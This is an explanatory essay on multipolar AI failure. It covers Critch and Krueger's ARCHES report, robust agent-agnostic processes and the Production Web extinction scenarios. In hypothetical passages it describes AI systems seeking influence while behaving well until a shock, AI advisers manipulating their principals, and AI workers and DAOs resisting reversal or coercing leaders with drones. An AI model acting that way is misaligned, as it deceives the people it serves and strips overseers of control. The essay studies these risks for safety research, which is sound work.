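# Multipolar AI failure and robust agent-agnostic processes: the debate since 2020

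## What a multipolar failure is, and the ideas behind it

A multipolar AI failure is a catastrophe that many AI systems, and the companies and governments that run them, cause together without any of them intending it. The idea belongs to the study of existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. Much of the early work on that risk concerned a single machine that escapes human control. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued that making each AI system serve its own user would not be enough to keep humanity safe, and in 2021 Critch published scenarios to show why. Critics replied that the scenarios could happen only if the AI systems in them failed to serve their users. Since 2025 much of the dispute has concerned "gradual disempowerment", a lasting loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step in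 the economy, culture and the state.

A principal is the person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a patient, a bank or an air force. Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its principal wants. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, because the definition doesn't require it to be good at what it is trying to do. The principal's aims don't have to be good either, so a system that faithfully helps a bank ruin its rivals is intent-aligned.

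In a unipolar scenario, one power dominates the world, which may be a state, a company or an AI system. In a multipolar scenario, several AI-enabled powers coexist. Arnold and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short reference entry on the Alignment Forum, defines the multipolar case as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The terms refer only to the number of powers, so they don't specify what goes wrong or how fast AI advances. A rogue AI could do great damage in a multipolar world, which could also end up with one dominant power. Critch's 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, includes multipolar stories in which AI advances slowly and others in which it advances fast.

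The best-known unipolar story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The first such system might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. It could then form a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. Bostrom adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so the winning system won't necessarily share human aims. If it doesn't, humanity is in serious trouble, but one can trace the failure to the system, the laboratory that built it, and perhaps a particular moment when someone should have switched it off.

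In Critch's scenarios, humanity dies out as a result of AI technology, but no single human or machine is the cause. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and regulators fall behind. Each handover makes sense to the company that makes it, and if any one company were removed, the others would carry on much as before.

### Two companies and human review

The smallest version of the problem involves two companies, A and B. Each uses AI to make business decisions and must choose whether to keep human review, in which staff check the AI's decisions before they take effect. Review catches mistakes, but it is slow. The numbers below show how well each company does, with A's result first and B's second.

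| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A gains one point by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop review and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is also a simple case of a bargaining failure, in which the parties fail to agree on an available outcome that they would all prefer.

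The outcome is the same whichever company moves first. Suppose A chooses first and B sees the choice. B will drop review whatever A does, which leaves A with 0 if it keeps review and 1 if it drops it. A can work this out in advance, so it drops review. The same reasoning applies if B chooses first. If both companies start with review and one drops it, that company gets 4 and the other gets 0 until it follows, after which both get 1. Predicting where the market will end up therefore does not require knowing which company is more reckless. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process like this, which tends to the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

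Putting scrupulous managers in charge of one company does little good. If A keeps review on principle and B drops it, A gets 0 and B gets 4, and if 0 means bankruptcy, the market soon consists of companies without review. Changing the payoffs works better. A fine of more than one point for dropping review makes keeping it the better choice whatever the other company does, and a contract with a large enough penalty would have the same effect.

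Repetition can help too. Suppose the companies play repeatedly, each can see what the other did, and each threatens to abandon review for good once the other does. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping review forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Dropping it is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping review is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/3, so two patient companies that can watch each other might well keep it. It is much less clear whether the same holds for hundreds of companies in dozens of countries, where new ones keep arriving.

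Every AI system in this game does what its company wants, which is why the game matters to people who doubt that intent alignment is enough. But the payoffs are assumed. If unreviewed AI made expensive mistakes, or if good tools made review nearly as fast as no review, dropping review would no longer yield a payoff of 4 and the dilemma would disappear. The table also includes only the two companies, and the people who live with the unreviewed decisions may lose far more than the companies do. It would take much more argument to show that such losses could lead to human extinction.

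### Where the idea came from

The eleventh chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* concerns multipolar scenarios, in which no single AI dominates. He thought these might arise on their own or because people chose them as the safer course. To forecast a world under one dominant AI, it may be enough to know that AI's goals and abilities, but with many AI systems one also has to know how they interact. Bostrom therefore used economics to ask what happens to wages when machines become a cheap substitute for human workers, and to living standards when a population can grow as fast as its resources allow.

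A world of many powers can go badly even if hardly anybody in it wants that. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014) collected cases in which people compete for one thing and can get ahead by sacrificing another. Once one competitor makes the sacrifice, the others must make it too or lose out. When all have made it, their relative positions are the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. For example, scientists compete for a fixed pot of money by spending ever longer on their grant applications. Alexander called such situations multipolar traps, and in the game above, the thing sacrificed is human review. He took the name Moloch from the poem *Howl*, in which Allen Ginsberg blamed the ancient god for modern civilization, and used it to show that no such being is behind a system that everyone hates and nobody in particular keeps going.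 As a remedy, Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to defeat these forces and optimize for human values. This fits a little awkwardly with the later debate, because it solves a multipolar problem by giving power to a single entity.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016) Alexander imagined what an economy might look like at the end of such a process. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a big yacht, and the batteries eventually help a mother drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each replacement is good for profits. An automated fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies,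 and the economy grows a great deal without serving anybody.

Alexander saw the obvious objection, which is that somebody has to want the batteries. One can imagine a closed loop, in which one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other forever. But the first companies had to sell to humans, the next ones to companies that sold to humans, and so on up the chain. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. Humans should also remain the ultimate shareholders, since human money funded the first company. Alexander concluded that people could drop out of the picture only by accident, for instance through drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer is slightly off from what the layer below it wants, the mine may end up serving no human purpose worth mentioning.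 (If each layer preserved 99 percent of the aim below it, which is a crude way to model the matter, a hundred layers would preserve about 37 percent.)

Alexander did not expect any of this to happen. He thought superintelligence was more likely to emerge abruptly in a laboratory, before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He also remarked that, in the long run, an ascended economy turns the political problem of regulating corporations into the scientific problem of giving AI the right goals, which fits the views of Critch's later critics fairly well.

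Policy researchers reached a similar idea. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse, where a person does harm with AI, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. They wanted analysts to look also at what researchers now call structural risk, which comes from the relations and incentives between actors, not from one actor's accident or malice. Changing one agent's behavior leaves such a risk roughly unchanged.

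Nuclear deterrence is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example. It depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI allowed rivals to track missiles and submarines that used to be safe, even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. War could follow even if every AI system worked as designed. They say this example is hypothetical. Their best-documented case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive. The crash is good evidence that competition can contribute to what looks like a technical fault, but weaker evidence that harm can occur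 without anyone being at fault, since the engineers could have left the brake on.

These writers mostly assumed that someone or something makes the decisions. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, asked whether advanced AI needs to be a decision-making agent at all. In his model, general intelligence can consist of an expanding collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further AI services, with each system confined to a bounded task. This gave later writers a picture of how very capable AI could spread through an economy with no single machine in charge. It also weakened the unipolar story, because Bostrom's "superpowers" are advantages over the rest of the world combined. At most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, and nobody holds it when many parties have comparable AI. Drexler did not think the result was automatically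 safe, since services that work together might come to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He asked for more research on how to prevent this.

Drexler was fairly relaxed about competition. He accepted that it pushes people to hand over tactical decisions where speed is decisive, as in missile defense or high-frequency trading. He argued that strategy is different because quality matters more than speed and there is usually time to think. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one on instinct. If that is right, a company gains very little by dropping human review of strategic decisions, and the two-company game has the wrong payoffs for the decisions that matter most. The argument depends heavily on whether strategy and tactics stay separate. A board has little control if it approves the five-year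 plan but sees none of the ten thousand automated deals that determine what the plan amounts to.

The precursor closest to Critch's scenarios is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes a slower failure than the stereotype, which Christiano doubted, of one malicious system taking its creators by surprise. Machine learning works by trial and error, which suits goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what to think. In his scenario, as AI gets better at the measurable goals, companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and police forces create a feeling of security instead of actual security. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never reach a point where they agree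 that things have gone wrong.

Christiano's other worry was about systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out many behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence has a reason to score well, so training may keep it along with the systems that just do their jobs. Such systems would make themselves useful until a shock, perhaps a war or a natural disaster, gave them more to gain by stopping. One automated failure would then set off others. Christiano thought the worry applied equally to a single computer and to an economy of interacting agents. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he argued that nobody could undo the delegation once people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. Those workers would collectively be much more powerful than people, would do nearly everything that gets done in the world, and would not want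 the change reversed.

Christiano nonetheless presented all of this as the result of failing to solve intent alignment. The advisers in his story manipulate the investors they are supposed to serve, whereas in the two-company game every AI system serves its company faithfully and both companies still end up worse off.

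## The 2020 case that aligning each AI with its user is not enough

In 2020, the worry that AI systems could faithfully serve their users and still ruin everyone became the basis of a research agenda. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examined how twenty-nine directions in AI research might help or harm humanity's chances of survival. It addressed researchers who already took the risk of extinction seriously, and didn't try to show that AI is likely to cause it. Most of these researchers were working on how to get a single AI system to serve a single person. Critch and Krueger thought this work necessary, because if nobody can do that, arrangements with many people and many systems are very unlikely to go well. Their doubts were about what happens once that problem is solved.

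### Prepotence

The report introduces the term "prepotent" for AI that meets two conditions. First, deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. An AI can still be prepotent if people could steer the change a little.

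Critch and Krueger preferred this term to "superintelligence" for two reasons. First, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense outdoes people in practically every field, and AI could become dangerous with much less. It might be enough for a system to outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, to copy itself and use up resources faster than people can respond, or to persuade nations to give up control of what they own. Second, something can be dangerous without being more intelligent than its victim in any sense. A virus can kill a large animal just by getting past its immune system.

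The other reason, which matters more for multipolar failure, is that Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid assuming something like a rational agent with goals. Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to make that assumption. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether or not the units cooperate or come from the same maker. An economy of machines can therefore be prepotent even if no machine is especially clever or trying to take over.

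The definition doesn't fully cover coordination problems. In the two-company game, the companies could keep human review if they agreed to, so the AI they use isn't prepotent. A society that could stop but never agrees to is in a similar position. Critch and Krueger noted a related case, in which humanity could prevent its extinction at every point but never does. They called it potentially very important but set it aside.

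Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us, so a technology that unstoppably transformed the planet would probably make it uninhabitable for people unless someone had taken care to make it safe. Critch and Krueger call this the human fragility argument, and they use "misaligned" for any prepotent AI that humanity could not survive. They chose survival as the dividing line because people who disagree about what a good future looks like can mostly agree that extinction is bad.

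The argument is strongest for a technology picked at random from all possible ones, but nobody would deploy AI that way. An economy that grows out of the present one also starts from conditions in which people can live. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people put into safety, but decline to estimate how much would be enough. They mention both the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems and research on organizations, such as air traffic control, that have run hazardous systems for decades with very few failures.

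### From one user to many

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as people delegating tasks to machines. They sort cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, always listing the humans first. They count an institution as a single human if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One human principal | Single/single: a patient with a medical adviser | Single/multi: a bank with a fleet of trading programs |
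| Many human principals | Multi/single: several states that share one monitoring system | Multi/multi: rival banks, each with its own fleet |

They avoided the word "alignment" here because its meaning is fairly clear for one system and one person but ambiguous for several systems. "Aligned" could then mean that each system serves its own principal, or that the systems together do what people want. In the two-company game, each system serves its own principal, but together they do not do what people want.

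Suppose a laboratory works out how one person can reliably delegate to one powerful AI system, which Critch and Krueger call single/single delegation. They expect this situation to give way quickly to multi/multi delegation, in which many people delegate to many systems, and they call this the multiplicity thesis. More people will become involved because outsiders will want a share of the control over such an important system. Its builders may also start to disagree about its use, particularly if they never expected it to work and so never discussed the matter. The number of systems will grow too, because the builders can make money by selling copies and rival laboratories that see what the system can do will build their own. The engineers who designed the original system may never have studied how multiple such systems behave together.

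Critch and Krueger cite evidence both for and against the view that people will sort this out when the time comes. In its favor, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, banning the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. A community of engineers with no formal hierarchy has also managed to govern the basic protocols of the internet. As evidence against it, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms, and the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas but no tactics suited to them. They also ask what would happen if, ten years from now, half of all people could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase.

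These examples don't settle much. Fourteen years may be far more time than AI allows, while the flash crash ended in less than an hour and the markets survived it. Critch and Krueger conclude, without making a prediction, that it would be wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world urgently needs the answers. That conclusion is fairly modest and hard to disagree with, but it leaves open how much of the field's effort the problem deserves.

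### Two tiers of risk

The report sorts its dangers into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the ways AI that humanity cannot survive might come into use. A team might not realize that its system is prepotent, or that it is misaligned. The system might get out against the team's wishes, or the team might release it knowingly, out of malice, indifference or confusion. In the remaining case, no single team is responsible. For example, one group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and the system picks up an algorithm published by a second group. The combination is prepotent, although neither group built it. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic incentives and the damage comes from the total.

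Tier 2 covers social conditions that make the Tier 1 events more likely. One is poor public discussion of the risks, which can happen when too many false alarms wear out people's patience. Three other conditions have mattered more in the later debate.

The first is an unsafe race, in which two teams compete to build powerful AI and each takes risks that society would reject. Both may fully understand how hard the safety problems are and still move staff from safety to performance to win. Haste also makes it harder to secure the system against theft. Critch and Krueger suggest building AI that several parties can control together, so that a company or state can have a say without winning the race. They concede that competing companies would have trouble doing this without breaking antitrust law.

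The economic displacement scenario comes closest to the multipolar failures of the later literature. Automated companies spread through finance, manufacturing and supply chains, and then into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Eventually they can supply one another with everything they need, so people have nothing to offer in trade and lose their influence over what the companies do. The machine economy has become prepotent, and its waste and resource use threaten human life by default. No one was in charge of making this economy safe because no particular person or group deployed it.

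This is close to Alexander's ascended economy and is open to the objection he raised against his own idea. Humans would presumably own shares in the automated companies, and shareholders can give orders even if they have nothing to trade. Critch and Krueger describe the loss of bargaining power in some detail but don't explain how the owners lose control.

Enfeeblement means that people become physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them. This would be a loss in itself, and it becomes an existential risk if a less capable generation has to manage the dangerous technologies it inherited. Critch and Krueger propose tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory to detect a general decline. They admit that the evidence here was thin. Most research on how the internet affects mental and physical health was observational, which makes it hard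 to tell what causes what.

Better single/single delegation could worsen both the race to release AI systems and the enfeeblement of people who rely on them. A company that trusts its system may release it sooner, and a person with an excellent assistant has less reason to practice arithmetic. It could also lead people to conclude from their experience with simple machines that they can always turn off a faulty system, when they may not be able to turn off one that distributes their food.

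### A million operations

Critch (2020) went further that November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a long post on the Alignment Forum. Critch complained that people were using "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as near-synonyms. Alignment concerns whether a system serves its principal, whereas existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks as serious as human extinction. Critch thought progress on alignment was not enough for existential safety, and said this concern was about half the reason for writing the post.

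The post includes a calculation that shows how demanding safety becomes at scale. Critch lists several kinds of event that are likely to happen at least a million times, such as a person handing a task to an AI system, a company deploying AI in a new setting, one AI system upgrading another, or two systems interacting in a way that affects outsiders. He supposes that any such event could lead to a disaster that must never happen, and calculates how safe each one has to be for us to be just 55 percent confident that all million will be safe.

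If each event is safe with probability p, and the events are independent, the probability that all million are safe is p^1,000,000. For this to equal 0.55, p must be about 0.9999994, which means each event has a chance of disaster of roughly 6 in 10 million. If each event is 99.9999 percent safe, the chance of getting through all million falls to 37 percent. At 99.999 percent, it falls to about 1 in 22,000.

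Testing won't easily provide that sort of assurance. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times, under changing conditions, when it has only been safe a thousand times under controlled ones. Even if conditions stayed the same, a thousand trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, and that is some 5,000 times the rate that the calculation allows.

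There are reasons not to take the figure too literally. Events involving copies of the same AI model are far from independent. In the extreme case, either all million are safe or none is, so 55 percent confidence that one is safe is also 55 percent confidence that all are. It also means that a hidden flaw would be in every copy. The calculation ignores any chance to notice and correct problems, and very few acts of delegation could lead to extinction on their own. Critch has a second version for harms that add up, such as pollution. If society can tolerate at most 100 units of damage from a million operations, each can cause at most 0.0001 units on average. (The post gives a figure ten times smaller, apparently by mistake.) This version seems closer to the multipolar worry, because no single operation has to be dangerous.

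### Governance demands and the scores

Critch's advice is based on what customers will pay for. Customers want products that do what they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to work on single/single alignment. Customers have much less reason to pay for protecting third parties. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the 2020 report, Critch said the most likely source of existential risk was this kind of externality, harm to third parties, among many competing AI systems and their owners.

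The pressure to prevent them has to come from elsewhere. Critch uses the term "governance demands" for social and political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid effects on society as a whole, such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. Legislators are reluctant to require what seems technically impossible. If a solution is ten years of research away, companies can plausibly say that nobody could comply, but this is harder to argue once a solution exists. Computer scientists can therefore help by anticipating demands and publishing honest partial solutions before they arise. Critch considered this the most important work they could do for existential safety.

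Some readers doubted this account of what holds regulation back. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, commented on the post that such companies must document every step of development and that a regulator can keep their products off the market. He argued that the same rules could apply to powerful AI without new research. Daniel Filan objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, and that established companies often capture the regulator. Critch agreed that researchers should serve only the legitimate demands, but still valued imperfect rules such as Europe's data protection law because they get the process started.

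Critch scored ten existing research areas on how much new contributions would help existential safety, and called the scores "entirely subjective". They reflect how people are likely to use the results, including harmful uses, so an area can score low even if a careful researcher could do good with it. In the table, "zero" means that the simplest setting for the research involves no human.

| Research area | Simplest setting (humans/AI systems) | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
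|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | Zero/single | 3 |
| Minimizing side effects | Single/single | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 |
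| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 |

Preference learning teaches AI systems what people want, and is fairly central to alignment research. Critch gave it a score of 1 because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. Better preference learning would also bring powerful systems into use sooner.

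Critch gives a score of only 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems that act in the same environment, even though he is worried about many AI systems. He thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. The most promising projects seek cooperation between separately trained systems with competing goals, which could prevent destructive conflicts. But machines that become very good at cooperating with each other may no longer need people.

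Interpretability, which makes AI systems understandable to humans, gets 8 although it usually involves one person and one machine. Developers can use it to judge what they have built, and others can use it to hold developers responsible. Critch's more distinctive reason is that competing institutions and nations will find it easier to cooperate if each can understand how the others' systems work. This could, for example, help them check whether the others are keeping to a treaty.

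Accountability research, which aims to make it possible to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do, also gets a score of 8. Critch compared technology companies with drug companies, which need permission to create a virus and must follow safety rules and accept outside inspections. A technology company could build something more dangerous in private with almost no such obligations. Critch hoped that researchers who came to dislike unaccountable products would also come to dislike unaccountable companies.

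Computational social choice gets a 7. It studies how algorithms can turn many people's preferences into a group decision, which is hard even when those preferences are perfectly known. Suppose one person ranks three plans A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Even if each person had an AI system that understood them completely, no plan would be preferred by a majority to both of the others.

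Critch expected the field to play a large role in the future. Once companies can build powerful AI that serves individuals well, they will come under pressure to sell it, and it will spread widely. Society will then become more complicated and change too fast for humans to follow. Algorithms will have to help keep other algorithms in check, and people will need to decide what rules the algorithms should follow. Critch calls a broadly acceptable set of such rules an "algorithmic social contract", and credits the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan with arguing for one earlier. Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave the rules for future AI systems to write, because people who hadn't studied the problem couldn't tell whether the results were reasonable.

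Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, saw a problem with the scores even if one accepts Critch's aims. Governance demands typically require AI systems to have some property that is easy to name and hard to define, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, engineers have to teach the system what the property is and then make sure it persists in unfamiliar conditions. The first task is very close to preference learning and the second is robustness, the two areas at the bottom of the list. Christiano asked what would be missing if existing firms and governments simply used aligned AI to do their work. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant increases each person's agency without making society any healthier. He argued that AI systems should fit into society from the start, which requires them to be transparent and recognizably fair to people other than their users.

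### Kosoy's three outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, restated the argument in a comment on Critch's post by dividing progress in AI into three dimensions. Capability is what the systems can do. "Atomic" alignment, also called single/single alignment, is the ability to align one system with one user. "Social" alignment is the ability to align all AI systems collectively with society. In Kosoy's account, the future depends on which of these dimensions keep pace with the others.

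In outcome A, atomic alignment falls behind capability. Powerful AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing that people value. In outcome B, atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't. AI serves a small part of the population, which gains absolute power and abuses it, perhaps after wars between factions. In outcome C, both keep up and the future is good for everyone. Kosoy thought C was arguably better than B and B better than A, although some imaginable versions of B are worse than A.

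Critch concluded that social alignment should get much more attention. Kosoy was less convinced, because the conclusion depends on several things the post hadn't established: how fast each kind of alignment would advance anyway, how hard each is, whether social alignment has to wait for progress on atomic alignment, and how bad outcome B would be for people outside the elite.

A simple model shows how much depends on that last point. Let outcome A be worth 0, outcome C be worth 1, and outcome B be worth b, between 0 and 1. Let a be the probability that atomic alignment keeps pace, and s the probability that social alignment does too if atomic alignment has. The expected value of the future is a × [s + (1 − s)b]. A small increase in a is worth s + (1 − s)b per unit, and a small increase in s is worth a(1 − b). Suppose a is 0.8 and s is 0.4. If B is as bad as A (b = 0), these values are 0.4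 and 0.8, so improving social alignment is worth twice as much. If B is half as good as C (b = 0.5), they are 0.7 and 0.4, so improving atomic alignment is worth more. The model leaves out how much effort each improvement would take, which Kosoy's other considerations address.

Christiano suspected that Critch was less concerned about outcome B, in which a minority gets what it wants, than about futures in which nobody does. If those futures end in extinction, b is close to 0 and the case for social alignment is much stronger, provided that such a failure is reasonably likely even if each AI system serves its user. Kosoy had asked for more detailed arguments on points like these. Critch answered the following year by linking to a new set of scenarios, and wrote that such failures made up most of the probability he put on human extinction from advanced AI.

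## Robust agent-agnostic processes and the scenarios that illustrate them

Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. It contains six short scenarios that all end in human extinction. They illustrate RAAPs, which are processes that tend to produce the same result whichever agents carry out their steps. Critch thought the resulting problems could be solved but didn't argue for this in the post, since bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them.

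### The walk to the restaurant

Critch's everyday example of a RAAP is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front tend to choose the route and those at the back tend to follow, but anyone can change places along the way.

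Such a process can be hard to change through one person. Someone who tries to talk a single walker out of dinner has to overcome that walker's wish to stay with the others. It may be easier to persuade everyone at once, perhaps by pointing out that the restaurant looks full and that they could still eat together by cooking at home. Critch suspects that some dangerous processes involving AI are similar, in that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies wouldn't be enough to stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society as a whole.

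A robust process probably has some feedback that returns it to its course after a disturbance. Critch calls this feedback a control loop, and wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust". On the walk, the loop is the straggler's wish to rejoin the group. In an economy, it can be competitive pressure. As in the two-company game, a company that brings back human review loses business to its rivals until it drops the review or shrinks. The loop breaks if customers stay with the slower company, or if that company can survive without them.

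Critch traces these processes to the rules under which agents interact. Economists call a set of such rules a mechanism, and an auction is a typical example. Sociologists use the word "field" for a social arena in which the surrounding structure, rather than freedom or chance, explains what people do. Critch's summary is that mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs. In the game with two companies, the payoffs would be the mechanism, the market in which the companies watch each other would be the field, and the slide toward dropping human review would be the RAAP. This is only the outline of a theory, because the post doesn't explain how to tell which mechanisms lead to which processes.

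Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and commented on the forum as tkgilbert, emphasized roles. On this reading, a process is agent-agnostic if roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions better than facts about particular agents do. Someone studying a multipolar failure would ask whether the market had monopolies, whether companies had captured their regulators and whether there were unions, and would not expect the behavior of particular firms to explain the failure on its own. This claim is a little weaker than Critch's, since roles can explain most of what happens in a process even if it doesn't always end the same way.

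It is tempting to think of the process itself as an agent, and Critch gives an informal definition for readers who want to. An agent R is a RAAP running on the agents A₁, …, Aₙ if it meets two conditions:

- R's boundary cuts across the boundaries of its hosts, so that part of each host belongs to R and part doesn't.
- R tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with one of the hosts.

A company that can survive the resignation of any employee seems to fit the definition. The company includes its employees' working hours but not their family lives. Critch thought the definition might suggest research ideas but advised against using it to interpret the stories, because it would cause more confusion than it was worth. That seems sensible, because competitive pressure has no plans, and a reader who imagines that it does will look for a mastermind. Critch wanted people to look for feedback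 that isn't located in any of the usual characters.

### The Production Web

Four of the six stories are versions of what Critch calls the Production Web. Version 1a starts with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and settle some conflicts without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives, and companies that hold back start to fall behind.

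The most automated companies can close deals faster and handle more of them at once, so they increasingly trade with one another. The first are in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. Manufacturers join later, with robots that can build almost anything given the right materials, space, electricity and a few 3D printers. Together these companies form the Production Web, which can keep operating without outside input. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can, among other things, improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

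Up to this point, hardly anyone has much to complain about, because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. But banks run by humans are now too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. The courts are little help either, because antitrust law is based mainly on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing very well. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

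Each company's objective could loosely be described as maximizing production in its industry, but it is actually a large, opaque network of parameters that developers trained to produce good business results in the early days of the software boom. People eventually agree that these objectives are incompatible with their long-term survival, but by then the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out.

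In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The original tool writes code from engineers' instructions and takes over their work, sometimes including the chief technology officer's. Companies still have to negotiate with customers and with each other, so some use the tool to create negotiation software. Later, one company in the web builds a management assistant that decides what to make next and instructs the coding software. The rest of the story is the same.

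In version 1c, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies' transactions. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' output and exports boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or decline in importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find that they could do this only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Competition puts pressure on countries to loosen their rules, much as it puts pressure on companies to give up human review.

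Version 1d is much faster. A fictional company, CoinMart, wants people to use its digital currency, so it releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use this to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which in the story are programs that find business opportunities, broker the deals by email and take a cut. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. To earn more, they buy computing power from human companies and experiment to improve their bargaining algorithms. By day 90, many can predict and deal with human institutions extremely well. Anonymous news sites run by DAOs begin to leak true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to do business with DAOs. By day 150, nearly every major company has an arrangement with one.

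In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys control of major real estate companies. It hires 100,000 carpenters to build 10,000 free houses a day, and robots later raise the rate to 100,000 a day. Many homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars and yachts. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and lethal drones are sent to some of the leaders to pressure them to comply. Three DAOs then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more every day until its resources run out. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. People die out for the same reasons as in the slow versions.

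| Version | What AI takes over first | What banks and governments do | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies bypass the banks, and regulators lose track | Years |
| 1b | Engineering | Same as 1a | Years |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate, and regulators demand reports until countries compete to loosen the rules | Years |
| 1d | Bargaining | Governments react slowly because DAOs seem beneficial | Days and months |

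In all four versions, automation increases, humans lose control and then humans die. Market pressure to produce more, faster, is present throughout. Critch suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because this pressure seems realistic.

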